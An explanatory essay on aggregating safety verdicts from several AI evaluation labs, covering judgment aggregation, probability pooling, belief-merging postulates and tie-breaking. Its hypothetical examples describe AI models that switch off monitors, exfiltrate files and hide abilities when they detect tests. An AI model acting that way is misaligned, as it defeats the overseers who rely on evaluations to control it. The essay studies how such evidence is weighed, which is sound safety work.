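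Neither vote accounts for the size of the majorities. In *Voting Procedures for Complex Collective Decisions*, Rabinowicz and Bovens consider a version of premise voting that does. In the three-lab example, each premise won by two votes to one. If the labs are right 75% of the time and each premise started at 50%, a two-to-one vote makes a premise 75% likely. The probability that both are true is then 56%, so "unsafe" is only slightly more likely than not. If the labs are right 60% of the time, that probability is 36%. Premise voting treats both narrow majorities as certainties, which is why voting on the conclusion can do better with a few weak labs. Both probabilities are above the 11% threshold, so either would still justify action.

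*The Smoothed Likelihood of Doctrinal Paradox* (2021) points out that it is uncertain how often the two votes conflict in practice. In the simple model, where three labs each judge a premise correctly 75% of the time, the votes conflict 12% of the time when the AI model is unsafe and 4% of the time when only one premise is true. Labs that share a grader would make the same mistakes, so the real figures could be quite different.

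### Why a better voting rule doesn't solve the problem

The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved in 2007 that the conflict isn't specific to majority voting. As List explains, their theorem applies to questions linked like the three above, and shows that the following conditions can hold together only if one lab's answers always become the group's:

- **Any input:** the rule works for every combination of complete and consistent answers.
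- **Rational output:** the group's own answers are always complete and consistent.
- **One standard for every question:** the group's answer to a question depends only on the labs' answers to that question, and the same standard applies to every question and to both "yes" and "no".
- **Unanimity:** if all labs give the same set of answers, the group adopts it.

The table of three labs shows the core of the proof. Suppose that agreement between Labs 1 and 2 is enough for a "yes", and so is agreement between Labs 1 and 3. The group must then accept that the model is capable and that its safeguards fail, so it must also accept that the model is unsafe, even though only Lab 1 does. Since the same standard applies to every question, Lab 1 alone must be able to decide all of them. In general, whenever two groups of labs are each enough for a "yes", the labs they have in common are enough too, and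 repeating the argument leaves a single lab that decides every question.

Different questions could reasonably have different standards, but the theorem holds even then if the questions are more tightly linked. With only these three questions, however, the group can also guarantee consistent answers by saying "yes" only if every lab does, and "no" otherwise. This is a terrible rule for detecting danger, because it would clear a model whenever a single lab disagreed.

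The theorem also stops applying if some combinations of answers never occur. Suppose the labs can be placed in a row so that, on every question, all the "yes" answers are at one end. The majority then always agrees with the middle lab, whose answers are consistent. Such an order might exist if the labs differed only in how strict they were. There isn't one in the example because Lab 2 is more worried than Lab 3 about one premise and less worried about the other.

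A group could instead leave some questions unanswered. List shows that requiring a large enough majority for every answer prevents contradictions. That majority is more than two thirds of the labs for two premises and a conclusion, and more than five sixths for five premises and a conclusion. Three labs would have to be unanimous, so in the example they would answer none of the three questions.

List thinks the most promising approach is to stop treating the questions separately. Premise voting does this by deriving one answer from the others, and distance-based rules, described earlier, by comparing whole sets of answers. For the three judges, however, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* calculates that the distance-based approach produces a three-way tie between the judges' own positions.

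Giving up separate treatment makes the result easier to manipulate. Under premise voting, Lab 3 can prevent a verdict of "unsafe" by pretending to believe the safeguards work. The group then votes two to one that they work and reaches the conclusion Lab 3 wanted. A developer voting on its own model would have an obvious motive to do this.

### Averaging the labs' probabilities

Verdicts can be combined in more ways if labs report probabilities. *The aggregation of propositional attitudes* (Dietrich and List, 2010) shows that conditions much like those above allow weighted averages for probabilities, although they leave only dictatorships for yes-or-no answers.

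Suppose three labs put the probability that a model is over the limit at 10%, 10% and 60%. Linear pooling multiplies each report *pᵢ* by a weight *wᵢ*, with the weights adding up to 1, and sums the results:

pooled probability = Σ *wᵢpᵢ*

With equal weights this gives 27%. Logarithmic pooling averages the logarithms of the odds instead:

log(*P*/(1 − *P*)) = Σ *wᵢ* log(*pᵢ*/(1 − *pᵢ*))

Here *P* is the pooled probability. The labs' odds are 1/9, 1/9 and 3/2, which gives pooled odds of about 0.26, or a probability of 21%. For a question with two possible answers, this method is the same as geometric pooling, which takes the geometric mean of the labs' probabilities for each answer and rescales the results to add up to 100%.

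Linear pooling, which averages the labs' probabilities, lets the group handle each question separately, and the results always obey the laws of probability. But it can make two findings dependent even when every lab treats them as independent. Suppose a model is unsafe if it is capable of an attack and its safeguards fail. One lab gives each of these a probability of 10%, and another gives each 90%. Both labs treat the two as independent, so their probabilities that the model is unsafe are 1% and 81%, which average to 41%. Averaging the labs' probabilities for each finding first gives 50% for each, and multiplying these gives 25%.

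So combining the labs' probabilities for the premises can also give a different answer from combining their probabilities for the conclusion. 41% makes sense if one of the labs is probably right about both questions, and 25% makes sense if a lab that is right about one is no more likely to be right about the other. Dietrich and List (2014), in *Probabilistic Opinion Pooling*, similarly argue that a group needn't preserve independence that is merely accidental.

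The order of averaging and updating can also matter. Suppose the three labs report probabilities of 10%, 10% and 60% that the model is over the limit, and a public test then produces a result four times as likely if the model is over the limit as if it is not. If the labs update their reports before averaging them, the result is 49%, but if they average first, it is 59%. With a threshold of 54%, the verdict depends on the order. Logarithmic pooling gives 51% either way.

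However, logarithmic pooling gives a very confident lab far more influence than linear pooling does. If two labs report 60% and a developer reports 0.01% for its own model, linear pooling gives 40% and logarithmic pooling gives 6%. A report of zero would force the pooled probability to zero, whatever the others found. A group that uses this method should probably limit how extreme a report can be.

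Dietrich and List conclude that linear pooling can be justified as a fair procedure but not as the best use of evidence. To use evidence well, they recommend geometric pooling when people base their opinions on the same information, and multiplying their probabilities when each person has private information.

Averaging is easiest to defend when the labs have the same information. *Opinion Pooling* (Elkin and Pettigrew, 2025) describes an example from the philosopher David Christensen in which two equally capable friends split a restaurant bill in their heads. One gets $43 per person and the other gets $45. Because they have the same information, Christensen argues that both should give the two answers equal credence. Labs that read the same transcripts and reached different probabilities would be in a similar position.

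### What a reported probability conceals

When labs have separate evidence, the right answer may be nowhere near the average. It depends on the labs' starting odds, which the final probabilities don't reveal. If *n* labs started from the same odds and their evidence is independent once it is given whether the model is over the limit, the correct combination is:

combined odds = (product of the reported odds) / (starting odds)^(*n* − 1)

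The division removes the extra copies of the starting odds, so that they count only once. The reports of 10%, 10% and 60% could then mean very different things:

| Every lab started at | What the labs' evidence shows | Correct combined probability |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | All three found evidence of a breach | 99.5% |
| 10% | Only the third lab's evidence changed its estimate | 60% |
| 50% | Two labs found strong evidence against a breach, and the third found weak evidence for one | 2% |

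If the labs started at a probability of 10%, the two that still report 10% have learned nothing on balance, and averaging would dilute the third lab's evidence. If they started at 50%, each of those two has a result nine times as likely from a model within the limit as from one over it. The linear average of 27% would be right only if all the labs had started at about 18%, and the logarithmic average of 21% only if they had started at about 21%.

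The assessor could also report a range instead of an average. Elkin and Pettigrew discuss methods that represent a group's opinion as a set of probabilities, in this case everything from 10% to 60%. That range shows how far apart the labs are, but two of the three correct answers in the table lie outside it. To find the correct answer, the assessor needs the labs' likelihood ratios, which can also be used to combine verdicts from labs that started from different odds.

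### Grades, track records and shared tests

Many verdicts are grades such as "low", "medium", "high" and "critical". Two labs can give a model different grades even if they agree on its harm rate. If "high" begins at a harm rate of 0.5% at one lab and 2% at another, a model with a rate of 1% will be "high" at the first and may be "medium" at the second. An assessor should therefore convert the grades into ranges of harm rates before comparing them.

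Turning grades into numbers and averaging them is risky even when the labs use the same scale. If "low", "medium", "high" and "critical" count as 1, 2, 3 and 4, then two verdicts of "low" and one of "critical" average to "medium". If each grade counts as ten times worse than the one below, the average falls between "high" and "critical". The median verdict, here "low", doesn't depend on the numbering. It also never leads to the doctrinal paradox, because labs that use the same scale can be ranked from least to most worried. But it doesn't reflect how serious the most worried lab thinks the danger is.

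An assessor can use a lab's past verdicts to estimate how strongly its grades indicate that a model is over the limit. Suppose that Lab 1 gave a "high" to 60% of the models that later proved to be over the limit and 20% of those that didn't, while Lab 2 did so for 30% and 3%. A "high" from Lab 1 then multiplies the odds that a model is over the limit by 3, and one from Lab 2 multiplies them by 10. The assessor can combine the two grades even if the labs never explain their scales.

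The same reasoning gives weights for yes-or-no votes. If the labs judge independently and start from even odds, and each is as reliable on safe models as on unsafe ones, the best weight for a lab that is right with probability *p* is log(*p*/(1 − *p*)). That weight is 2.2 for a lab that is right 90% of the time and 0.41 for one that is right 60% of the time, so one of the better labs should outvote five of the weaker ones.

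Few labs will have a long enough record for the assessor to use such weights with confidence. If a lab was right in 9 of 10 past cases, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy runs from 55% to 99.7%, which corresponds to weights from about 0.2 to 6. A single accuracy figure can also mislead. If 5% of models are over the limit, a lab that clears every model will be right 95% of the time, so the assessor needs separate records of misses and false alarms.

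Weights are harder to interpret in linear pooling. *Testimony as evidence* (2012) examines whether weights that represent respect for each person's opinion are compatible with updating by the rules of probability, and concludes that standard linear averaging doesn't give such weights the role they should have. One difficulty is that no weighted average of the three labs' reports could exceed 60%, even when the correct answer was 99.5%.

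Linear pooling doesn't, in general, allow a lab to have more weight on its own speciality. Suppose there are three possible explanations for a deleted file. Lab 1 gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, and Lab 2 gives them 10%, 30% and 60%. If Lab 1 gets 80% of the weight on the first explanation and Lab 2 gets 80% on the third, the pooled probabilities are 50%, 30% and 50%, which add up to 130%. Dietrich and List explain that each person's weight has to be the same for every event to guarantee a coherent result.

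Weighting by accuracy also doesn't prevent double counting. In the earlier example of labs with 30% power and 5% false alarms, suppose that two labs report a breach and one doesn't. If all three ran separate tests, the probability of a breach rises from 10% to 75%. If the two alarms came from the same test run, they should count as one, and the probability rises only to 33%. A threshold of 54% lies between these two results, so the shared run changes the verdict.

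The same problem arises with probabilities. Suppose every lab started at 50% and the two reports of 10% relied on the same evidence. Counting that evidence once gives a combined probability of 14%, instead of the 2% that comes from counting it twice. Averages change as well, because the two labs should share the weight of one. Linear pooling gives 35% instead of 27%, and logarithmic pooling gives 29% instead of 21%.

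Most overlap is partial and harder to spot. Dietrich and Spiekermann note in *Independent Opinions?* (2013) that opinions can depend on each other even if the people who hold them never interact. Shared tasks and graders can make the labs' verdicts depend on each other in this way. An assessor who receives only verdicts should at least ask each lab which tests, graders and transcripts it relied on.

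## How do formal merging rules handle contradictory findings?

Voting and averaging require the labs to answer the same questions. Often the labs have different findings, some of them contradictory, and an assessor wants to know what follows from all of them together. Belief merging is the branch of logic that combines such findings into one consistent set. The set must be consistent because in ordinary logic a contradiction implies every statement. If the set included both the claim that a model switched off its monitor and the claim that it didn't, it would imply both that the model is safe and that it isn't.

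*Merging and Evolution of Data Bases* (2026) avoids this by using logics in which a merged database can contain a contradiction without implying every statement. This keeps a record of the conflict, but anyone who has to act on the disputed point still has to resolve it.

### Keeping the largest consistent parts

The simplest approach is to put all the labs' statements into one list and delete only enough of them to remove the contradictions. *Combining Multiple Knowledge Bases* (Baral, Kraus and Minker, 1991) gives algorithms for this. There is usually more than one way to choose the deletions, and each leaves a maximal consistent subset, meaning that putting back any deleted statement would cause a contradiction. A cautious assessor accepts only what follows from all of these subsets.

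In the earlier example of three labs and a monitor, the findings conflict only on whether the model can tell when it is being tested, so there are two maximal consistent subsets, one with "can tell" and one with "can't tell". Both contain the undisputed statements about the monitor, so both imply that the model is over the risk limit.

But the method leaves open whether the model can tell, although two labs say it can and only one says it can't. The question would stay open even if 99 labs said it can, because the combined list contains each statement once, however many labs hold it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a similar case in which three of four medical experts consider a vaccine effective in people over 65 and one considers it ineffective. The maximal consistent subsets don't settle whether the vaccine is effective in that group.

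The result also depends on how the labs word their findings. Suppose one lab records "the model can tell" and "the model deleted the file" as two statements, and another lab records that the model didn't delete the file. Both maximal consistent subsets then include "the model can tell", which nobody disputes. If the first lab had joined its two findings with an "and", the assessor would have to keep or drop them together, and "the model can tell" would no longer follow from both subsets.

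Konieczny and Pino Pérez (2011), in *Logic Based Merging*, describe ways to take the number of labs into account again. One is to keep only the subsets compatible with the most labs. In the example with three labs, this rule selects the subset with "can tell", which is compatible with Labs 1 and 2, over the one compatible only with Lab 3. Its result still depends on how the findings are worded, and they report that no rule of this family meets all the standards they set for merging.

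### What a merging rule should do

Konieczny and Pino Pérez began publishing those standards, called postulates, in 1998. Their framework includes constraints, which are facts that the merged base has to respect whatever the labs believe. In plain words, the postulates require the following:

- The merged base respects the constraints, and is consistent as long as the constraints are.
- If the labs' findings are compatible with each other and with the constraints, the merged base contains all of them and nothing that doesn't follow from them.
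- Rewording a finding without changing its meaning doesn't change the result, and neither does swapping which lab holds which base.
- When a rule merges just two labs' bases, both of which respect the constraints, it favours neither. If the result is compatible with one base, it is compatible with the other.
- If two groups of labs merge their findings separately and some possibilities survive in both results, then merging everyone's findings leaves exactly those possibilities.
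- If a new constraint excludes some of the selected possibilities but not all of them, the rule selects exactly the ones that remain.

For example, suppose one group of labs narrows the cause of a deleted file to a misread instruction or a software fault, and another group narrows it to a software fault or sabotage. All the labs together must then conclude that it was a software fault.

Konieczny and Pino Pérez proved that every rule that satisfies the postulates, in effect, ranks all possible states of the world from most to least plausible, given the labs' bases, and selects the highest-ranked states that the constraints allow. The distance-based rule used earlier for five labs is one example.

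### Three labs and one incident

The assessor again counts the facts on which each state differs from each lab's base and combines the counts, but now considers only the states that the constraints allow. If a lab's base allows several states, the assessor counts differences from the closest one.

An example from Everaere and colleagues shows how much the result depends on how the assessor combines the counts. In a concrete version, three labs investigate an incident and ask whether the model switched off its monitor, whether it had administrator access and whether it copied files out of the network.

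- Lab 1 concludes that none of these happened.
- Lab 2 concludes that the model either switched off the monitor with administrator access, and may or may not have copied files, or copied files without doing either of the other things.
- Lab 3 concludes that all three happened.

Server records then establish that the model switched off the monitor, copied files, or did both, and that it could have done both only with administrator access. These two constraints exclude three of the eight combinations, including the one Lab 1 believes. Lab 1's base still affects the merged result, because some of the remaining combinations are closer to it than others.

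| Possible state | Lab 1 | Lab 2 | Lab 3 | Sum | Largest first | Smallest first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied files only | 1 | 0 | 2 | **3** | **2, 1, 0** | 0, 1, 2 |
| Copied files, had access | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Switched off monitor only | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 2, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 2 |
| Switched off monitor, had access | 2 | 0 | 1 | **3** | **2, 1, 0** | 0, 1, 2 |
| All three | 3 | 0 | 0 | **3** | 3, 0, 0 | **0, 0, 3** |

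Bold type marks the states that each rule selects. The sum rule adds the three counts and leaves three states tied at 3.

The Gmax, or leximax, rule gives priority to the lab that the result fits worst. It sorts each state's counts from largest to smallest and compares the largest first, moving to the next only to break ties. "All three" drops out at the first comparison because it differs from Lab 1 on three facts, and two states remain tied.

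Gmin, or leximin, sorts the counts from smallest to largest, so it favours states that match some labs exactly. "All three" matches Lab 2 and Lab 3 exactly, so it is the only winner.

All three rules satisfy every postulate, yet they give different answers to whether the model both switched off its monitor and copied files. Gmin gives "yes", Gmax gives "no" and the sum rule gives "undetermined". The postulates therefore rule out some bad methods but are far from enough to settle what the labs should conclude. The next section covers what an assessor should do with the tied states.

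The postulates do exclude a simpler version of Gmax that looks only at the largest count. In the example, four states have a largest count of 2, so they would all tie, even though two of them are worse than the others. For example, "copied files, had access" is as far from Labs 1 and 3 as "switched off monitor, had access" is, but further from Lab 2. The tie breaks the postulate about groups. Labs 1 and 3 alone would leave those four states, and Lab 2 allows only two of them, so merging all three labs should leave only those two.

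### Majority or compromise?

Konieczny and Pino Pérez distinguish majority rules from arbitration rules. Under a majority rule, any group's view prevails if enough other labs join it. The sum rule is a majority rule. In the example, a fourth lab would break the tie in favor of "all three" if it agreed with Lab 3, or "copied files only" if it agreed with Lab 1.

An arbitration rule, such as Gmax, selects a result that is not too far from anyone's position. Konieczny and Pino Pérez compare Gmax with the sum rule, using the example of four co-owners of a block of flats who are considering a swimming pool, a tennis court and a car park. Building two or more would raise the rent. Two owners want all three, one wants nothing built, and one wants the tennis court and the car park without a higher rent. The sum rule selects all three projects and the higher rent. Gmax selects either the tennis court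 alone or the car park alone, with no rent increase.

That is a poor way to find out what a model did, though it may be a fair way to treat neighbours. Suppose 98 more labs investigated the incident and all agreed with Lab 3 that all three things happened. Gmax would select the state in which the model switched off its monitor with administrator access and copied nothing. That state differs from Lab 1's report on only two facts, while "all three" differs on three, and no number of labs agreeing with Lab 3 can outweigh that difference.

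Gmin can also fail to follow a large majority, even though Everaere and colleagues class it as a majority rule. If the 98 extra labs agreed with Lab 1 instead, Gmin would still select "all three". It gives priority to exact matches, and no remaining state can match those 99 labs exactly because the server records exclude what Lab 1 believes. Of the three rules, the sum rule seems the most sensible for findings of fact, provided that the labs are about equally reliable and worked independently.

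Compromise can also produce a result that every lab rejects, as in the earlier case where all the labs believed that a chat version and an agent version had the same status but the merged base implied that they differed. *Disjunctive Merging* explains how this can happen under rules that seem to respect unanimity. Every rule that satisfies the postulates keeps any state that all the labs consider possible, but some of these rules don't meet the stronger requirement of accepting every statement that all the labs accept. Konieczny and Pino Pérez point out that the stronger requirement confines the result to states that at least one lab considers possible, unless the constraints exclude them all. They compare this to doctors who propose different treatments for a patient, where choosing one treatment is better than blending them. Gmin always meets the stronger requirement.

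### Choosing the list of facts

Counting facts treats them all as equally important, so the result can depend on which facts are on the list. In the earlier table of three labs, a model was unsafe if and only if it was capable of an attack and its safeguards failed. Lab 1 accepted both premises, and Labs 2 and 3 each accepted a different one. If the list includes "unsafe" as well as the two premises, the sum rule gives the three-way tie described earlier, with a total of 4 for each lab's position. If the list includes only the premises, and "unsafe" is shorthand for both being true, the totals are 2 for Lab 1's position and 3 for each of the others. Lab 1's position then has the lowest total, so the merged base implies that the model is unsafe.

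The postulate about wording doesn't prevent this, because it only covers different ways of stating a finding once the list of basic facts is fixed. An assessor should therefore agree on the list with the labs before seeing their findings. Leaving out conclusions that follow from other facts seems the better default, since including them counts the same disagreement twice.

Someone also has to turn the labs' reports into statements about those facts. Aghaebe, Apekey and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful Summarisation under Disagreement via Belief-Level Aggregation*, tried this with film reviews. A language model extracted each critic's opinion on seven aspects of a film, such as plot and pacing. A distance-based rule then merged the opinions, and a language model put the result into prose. This worked consistently well with different models. When the language model instead had to reconcile the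 reviews while writing, some models, such as GPT-5, did well, but others did much worse. An assessor could handle safety reports in the same three steps, though an error in extracting a technical finding would carry through to the merged result.

### When nobody knows which lab is more reliable

The standard postulates assume that all the labs are equally reliable. Liberatore (2022), in *Belief merging in absence of reliability information*, objects that not knowing which source is more reliable differs from knowing that they are equally reliable. Two experts are rarely equally reliable in the way that two identical thermometers side by side are.

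Liberatore's example has two sources that score three scenarios, where a higher score means less likely:

| Scenario | Source 1 | Source 2 | Total, equal weights | Total, Source 1 counted twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| B | 1 | 1 | **2** | **3** |
| C | 0 | 3 | 3 | **3** |

With equal weights, B is the most likely. But someone who learns that Source 1 is twice as reliable can no longer choose between B and C. Liberatore objects that more information should not lead to a less definite conclusion. This objection isn't decisive, because new information can reasonably make people less sure. But the example does show that the definite answer came from assuming the sources were equally reliable, which nobody had evidence for.

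Liberatore proposes trying every possible set of weights and accepting only what holds under all of them. In the incident example, the sum rule selects "copied files only" if Lab 1 has even slightly more weight than Lab 3, and "all three" if Lab 3 has slightly more. It selects "switched off monitor, had access" only if the two weights are exactly equal, and then that state ties with the other two. An assessor who knows nothing about the labs' reliability should therefore treat all three states as possible.

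This also gives a reason to use maximal consistent subsets. Suppose an assessor treats each lab's findings as a single statement and considers only whether a state contradicts it, not how many facts they disagree on. Liberatore proves that trying every set of weights then gives the same result as accepting what follows from every maximal consistent subset. Ignoring how many labs support a finding makes sense if one lab might be more reliable than all the others combined.

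The subsets in this result consist of whole labs, which can change the verdict. In the first example, Labs 1 and 2 form one subset and Lab 3 forms the other. Labs 1 and 2 together imply that the model is over the risk limit, but Lab 3 has no finding on that, so the question stays open, whereas merging statement by statement gave "over the limit". The choice between the two methods depends on whether a lab that is wrong about one thing is likely to be wrong about others. If Labs 1 and 2 misread one log and so misjudged whether the model can recognise tests, their other findings may be fine, but if they used a faulty version of the model, all their findings are in doubt.

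### Postulates for evidence

Williamson revises several of these postulates for use with evidence. Williamson rejects the one that requires a group to accept everything in its members' bases whenever the bases are compatible, and replaces it with two weaker requirements. The group must accept whatever every member accepts, and if the bases are compatible, it may accept only what follows from all of them together.

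The first demand applies even if the members have contradictory reasons. Suppose two labs think a model is over the limit, one because the model knew it was being tested and hid its abilities, and the other because it didn't know and behaved badly. The group would accept "over the limit" without accepting either reason. Williamson argues that a group can't be expected to have a justification for everything it takes for granted, since each justification would need another and no individual meets that standard either. This is a reasonable defence of the logic, but at least one of the labs must be wrong about the model, and an assessor should find out which before relying on their agreement.

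Williamson makes the postulate about favouring neither of two labs stricter. Under the revised version, if several labs share one base and a single lab's base contradicts it, the group may not simply adopt the majority's base. This is because the group has nothing yet that could show who is right when the evidence itself is in dispute. The restriction isn't based on fairness to the dissenter. All three rules in the incident example violate it, because if two labs say that a model can recognise tests and one says it can't, each rule yields the majority's finding. Williamson does allow a majority to prevail when the minority has accepted neither a finding nor its opposite.

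Williamson also weakens the postulate about groups. The whole group must still accept what both subgroups accept, but it needn't accept what only one of them does, even when their results are compatible. Williamson leaves the requirements of consistency and indifference to wording unchanged.

One rule is to accept whatever follows from every maximal consistent group of labs. Liberatore reaches the same rule by a different route. It meets all the revised postulates except the weakened one about groups, which Williamson suggests may be too strong.

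These rules leave many questions open, but the group can still estimate how probable each answer is. If 99 labs say that a model can recognise tests and one says it can't, the group can conclude that the model very probably can.

### Rates with margins of error

Konieczny and Pino Pérez leave numerical data outside the scope of their survey, and the logic does badly when labs treat measured rates as statements. Labs A, B and C, with 4, 5 and 5 harmful actions in 400 runs each, could each state a 95% confidence interval for the model's harm rate:

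| Method | Range for the harm rate |
|---|---|
| Lab A's statement | 0.27% to 2.54% |
| Labs B's and C's statements | 0.41% to 2.89% |
| Accept everything, since the statements are compatible | 0.41% to 2.54% |
| Accept only what every lab accepts | 0.27% to 2.89% |
| Pool the counts | 0.64% to 1.95% |

Only the pooled counts show that the model is over the 0.5% limit. The logical rules can't show this because they treat each interval as a set of rates that the lab hasn't excluded, without recording that rates near the middle fit the data better than rates near the ends. If 100 labs each saw 5 harmful actions in 400 runs, they would all report an interval of 0.41% to 2.89%, and merging those intervals under the logical rules would give the same interval again. Pooling the counts would narrow it to about 1.1% to 1.4%.

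Logical merging rules also treat chance differences as contradictions. Up to one in 20 of these intervals will miss the true rate even if no lab makes a mistake. With enough labs, some intervals won't overlap, and the merging rule will have to resolve a conflict that may be due only to chance.

Some methods merge ranges of probabilities directly. Williamson discusses the social entropy process, developed by George Wilmers, which finds the group probability that is closest overall to the members' ranges. Suppose 99 labs each report that a probability lies between 30% and 50%. The process gives 50%, because it chooses the least committal value when several fit equally well. If one more lab reports exactly 10%, the result drops to 29.7%. The 99 labs' ranges allow 30% as readily as 50%, so the additional lab can move the result to slightly below the bottom of their range.

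Williamson thinks this gives a single dissenter too much influence and describes a more cautious method. The group works out what each maximal consistent set of ranges allows, then accepts a range wide enough to cover all of those results. If one lab's range for a harm rate is 0.1% to 0.4% and another's is 1% to 2%, the group accepts only that the rate is between 0.1% and 2%. This method favors neither lab, but it still doesn't account for how many runs each lab did.

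Labs with both measured rates and other findings should therefore pool the rates statistically first. They can then add the result to the merged base as a single statement, such as "the harm rate is above 0.5%", and use logic to work out what follows from it and the other findings. They still have to decide how strong the statistical evidence must be before they treat that statement as true.

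## What should be done when several merged results are equally good?

Merging rules often produce ties, as the sum rule did in the incident investigation, and an assessor who needs one verdict then has to decide what to do with the tied results. For example, suppose again that a model is unsafe if and only if it is capable of a serious attack and its safeguards are broken. Lab A finds that the model is capable but its safeguards are sound, while Lab B finds that it is not capable but its safeguards are broken. Both labs report that the model is safe, for opposite reasons.

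| Possible state | Verdict | Facts that differ from Lab A | Facts that differ from Lab B | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capable, sound (Lab A's report) | Safe | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Capable, broken | Unsafe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incapable, sound | Safe | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Incapable, broken (Lab B's report) | Safe | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The sum rule ranks all four states equally, so its merged base contains no information. Gmax, which gives priority to the lab that the result fits worst, drops both labs' reports because they differ on two facts, and keeps the two mixed states, one unsafe and one safe. Gmin, which favours exact agreement, keeps the labs' own two reports, both safe. An assessor who asks whether the model is safe therefore gets "undetermined" from the sum rule and Gmax, but "yes" from Gmin.

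The right answer depends on how labs go wrong. Gmin's answer makes sense if one lab is right about everything, for example because the other tested the wrong version of the model. The four-way tie is more accurate if labs can be wrong about each question separately. If the labs are also equally reliable, their contradictory findings cancel out, and a group that began at 50% on each question stays there. The probability that the model is both capable and poorly safeguarded is then 25%, well above the 11% threshold from Williamson's table of utilities. More generally, if *q* is the probability that one lab is completely right and the two mixed states are equally likely, the probability that the model is unsafe is (1 − *q*)/2. The group would have to be more than 77% sure that one of the labs is completely right to clear the model at that threshold.

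The mixed state "capable and broken" implies that Labs A and B are each right about one question and wrong about the other. That may be true, but looking like a fair compromise between the labs is not a reason to believe it.

Each of Gmax's two results also contradicts both labs' reports. Requiring the merged base to be compatible with what each lab believes would prevent this, but Schwind and Marquis prove in *On Consensus in Belief Merging* that no rule can meet this requirement together with all the standard postulates.

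Adding "unsafe" to the list of facts would remove the difficulty, but only by wrongly counting the labs' shared conclusion as further evidence. The unsafe state would then differ from each lab's report on two facts, for a total of 4, while each of the other states would have a total of 2. All three rules would therefore return only safe states.

### Agreement for opposite reasons

Mongin (2015) calls this kind of agreement "spurious unanimity". The Pareto principle, widely used in economics, holds that if everyone prefers one option to another, society should too. In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin objects that the principle ignores people's reasons, and gives the example of a poor country that could build a bridge to a fast-growing neighbour. One group of citizens expects the bridge to bring in many products and people, and welcomes the end of the old way of life. The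 others value that way of life and expect the bridge only to make it a little more convenient. Everyone wants the bridge, but Mongin argues that an organisation willing to pay for it shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build.

In a formal version of the problem, two people choose the same option only because they disagree about the facts. Option 1 leads to outcome X if some event happens and to outcome Y if it doesn't, while Option 2 does the reverse. One person thinks the event is 80% likely and wants X. The other thinks it is 20% likely and wants Y. Each therefore sees an 80% chance of getting what they want from Option 1, and both choose it. But if they averaged their probabilities to 50%, each would find the two options equally good.

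Mongin concludes only that the agreement gives the group no reason for or against doing what everyone wants. Similarly, the labs' shared verdict of "safe" shouldn't reassure anyone much, though it doesn't show that the model is unsafe.

Agreement can also mislead when nobody's reasons conflict, as in the earlier example of two unequal bits. In Mongin's version, two people each privately draw a ball from an urn in which few balls are white, then put it back. If both say that the total number of white balls drawn is probably odd, each must have drawn white, so the total is two, which is even.

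Williamson nevertheless requires a group to accept whatever all its members accept, arguing, as described earlier, that nobody can justify everything they take for granted. Williamson adds that if a group needed grounds that none of its members could supply, it would have to invent them. For Labs A and B, all of Williamson's merging rules for statements give the same result as Gmin, that the model is safe.

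The argument works against a demand for grounds for everything, but the assessor needs only the much weaker demand that the reasons the labs actually gave for a shared conclusion don't contradict each other. This matters a lot because in Williamson's theory a group has to give its evidence a probability of 1. Once the group takes "safe" for granted, the probability of a breach is zero, so no threshold is low enough to raise an alarm.

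Williamson's own account of evidence suggests a better reply. Labs investigating whether a model is safe can take their test results for granted, but they should estimate the rest, including "capable" and "sound". Neither lab's evidence base then includes "safe", so the group can give a breach a probability of 25%.

### Why no rule can avoid every tie

Suppose two labs disagree about a single question, with Lab A answering "yes" and Lab B "no". No rule can treat the labs alike, treat "yes" and "no" alike, and always give one answer. To see why, suppose that such a rule exists and that it answers "yes". Now let both labs reverse their answers:

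1. The rule treats "yes" and "no" alike, so its answer must reverse too, to "no".
2. The new situation differs from the original only in which lab gave which answer. The rule treats the labs alike, so its answer must still be "yes".

These contradict each other, and a contradiction also follows if the rule begins with "no". *Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) presents this result as a simple example of an impossibility theorem.

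An odd number of labs prevents a tie on a single yes-or-no question, provided that none of them answers "don't know". With more options, an odd number may not be enough. *An Axiomatic Theory of Tie-Breaking* (Feys, 2026) describes a 1983 theorem by Hervé Moulin about *n* voters who each rank *m* options and must choose one. A rule that meets all three conditions exists only if *n* and *m*! (the product of the whole numbers from 1 to *m*) have no common factor above 1. With three possible explanations of an incident, no such rule exists if the number of labs is divisible by 2 or 3. Even where a suitable rule exists, the usual ones may still tie. *Breaking ties in collective decision making* (Bubboloni and Gori, 2017) notes that many classical rules guarantee a single answer only when there are two options and an odd number of voters.

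So an assessor has to give up one of the three conditions. Treating "safe" and "unsafe" alike seems the easiest to drop, since a missed danger and a false alarm rarely do equal harm.

Feys proves more generally that a fair method can group together options that can't be distinguished using the evidence, but any ranking within a group must be based on something else. Feys describes real tie-breaking systems as "honest until forced to be arbitrary". In the example, Labs A and B's own reports form one group, and the two mixed states form another. Nothing in the reports distinguishes "capable and broken" from "incapable and sound", because each matches each lab on one fact. The reports also don't show which group should come first. Gmin puts the labs' own reports first and Gmax puts the mixed states first, and both choices come from the rule rather than the evidence.

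Only one of the two mixed states is dangerous. A rule based only on the labs' reports can't reflect this difference, but an assessor can consider it when choosing between the results.

### Trying the remedies on the two labs

The table shows what the assessor would conclude about Labs A and B under each remedy that needs no new evidence:

| Remedy | Sum rule (all four states tied) | Gmax (mixed states tied) | Gmin (labs' own reports tied) |
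|---|---|---|---|
| Report only the answers that all tied results share | No answer | No answer | Safe |
| Report all tied results, joined by "or" | Nothing excluded | Safeguards are broken if and only if the model is capable | Safeguards are sound if and only if the model is capable |
| Act on the worst tied result | Unsafe | Unsafe | Safe |
| Give one lab priority | Safe | Still tied | Safe |
| Draw lots | 25% chance of "unsafe" | 50% chance of "unsafe" | Safe |

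Under Gmin, none of these remedies ever produces "unsafe", so whoever picked the merging rule has already decided the verdict.

One option is to **report only shared answers**, treating a question as settled only if every tied result gives the same answer. Everaere and colleagues do this when they compare merging with voting. The assessor never claims more than the merging rule supports, but may have no verdict to give. If the rules allow a release unless an assessor objects, the developer then decides whether to release the model, so giving no verdict has the same effect as a verdict of "safe".

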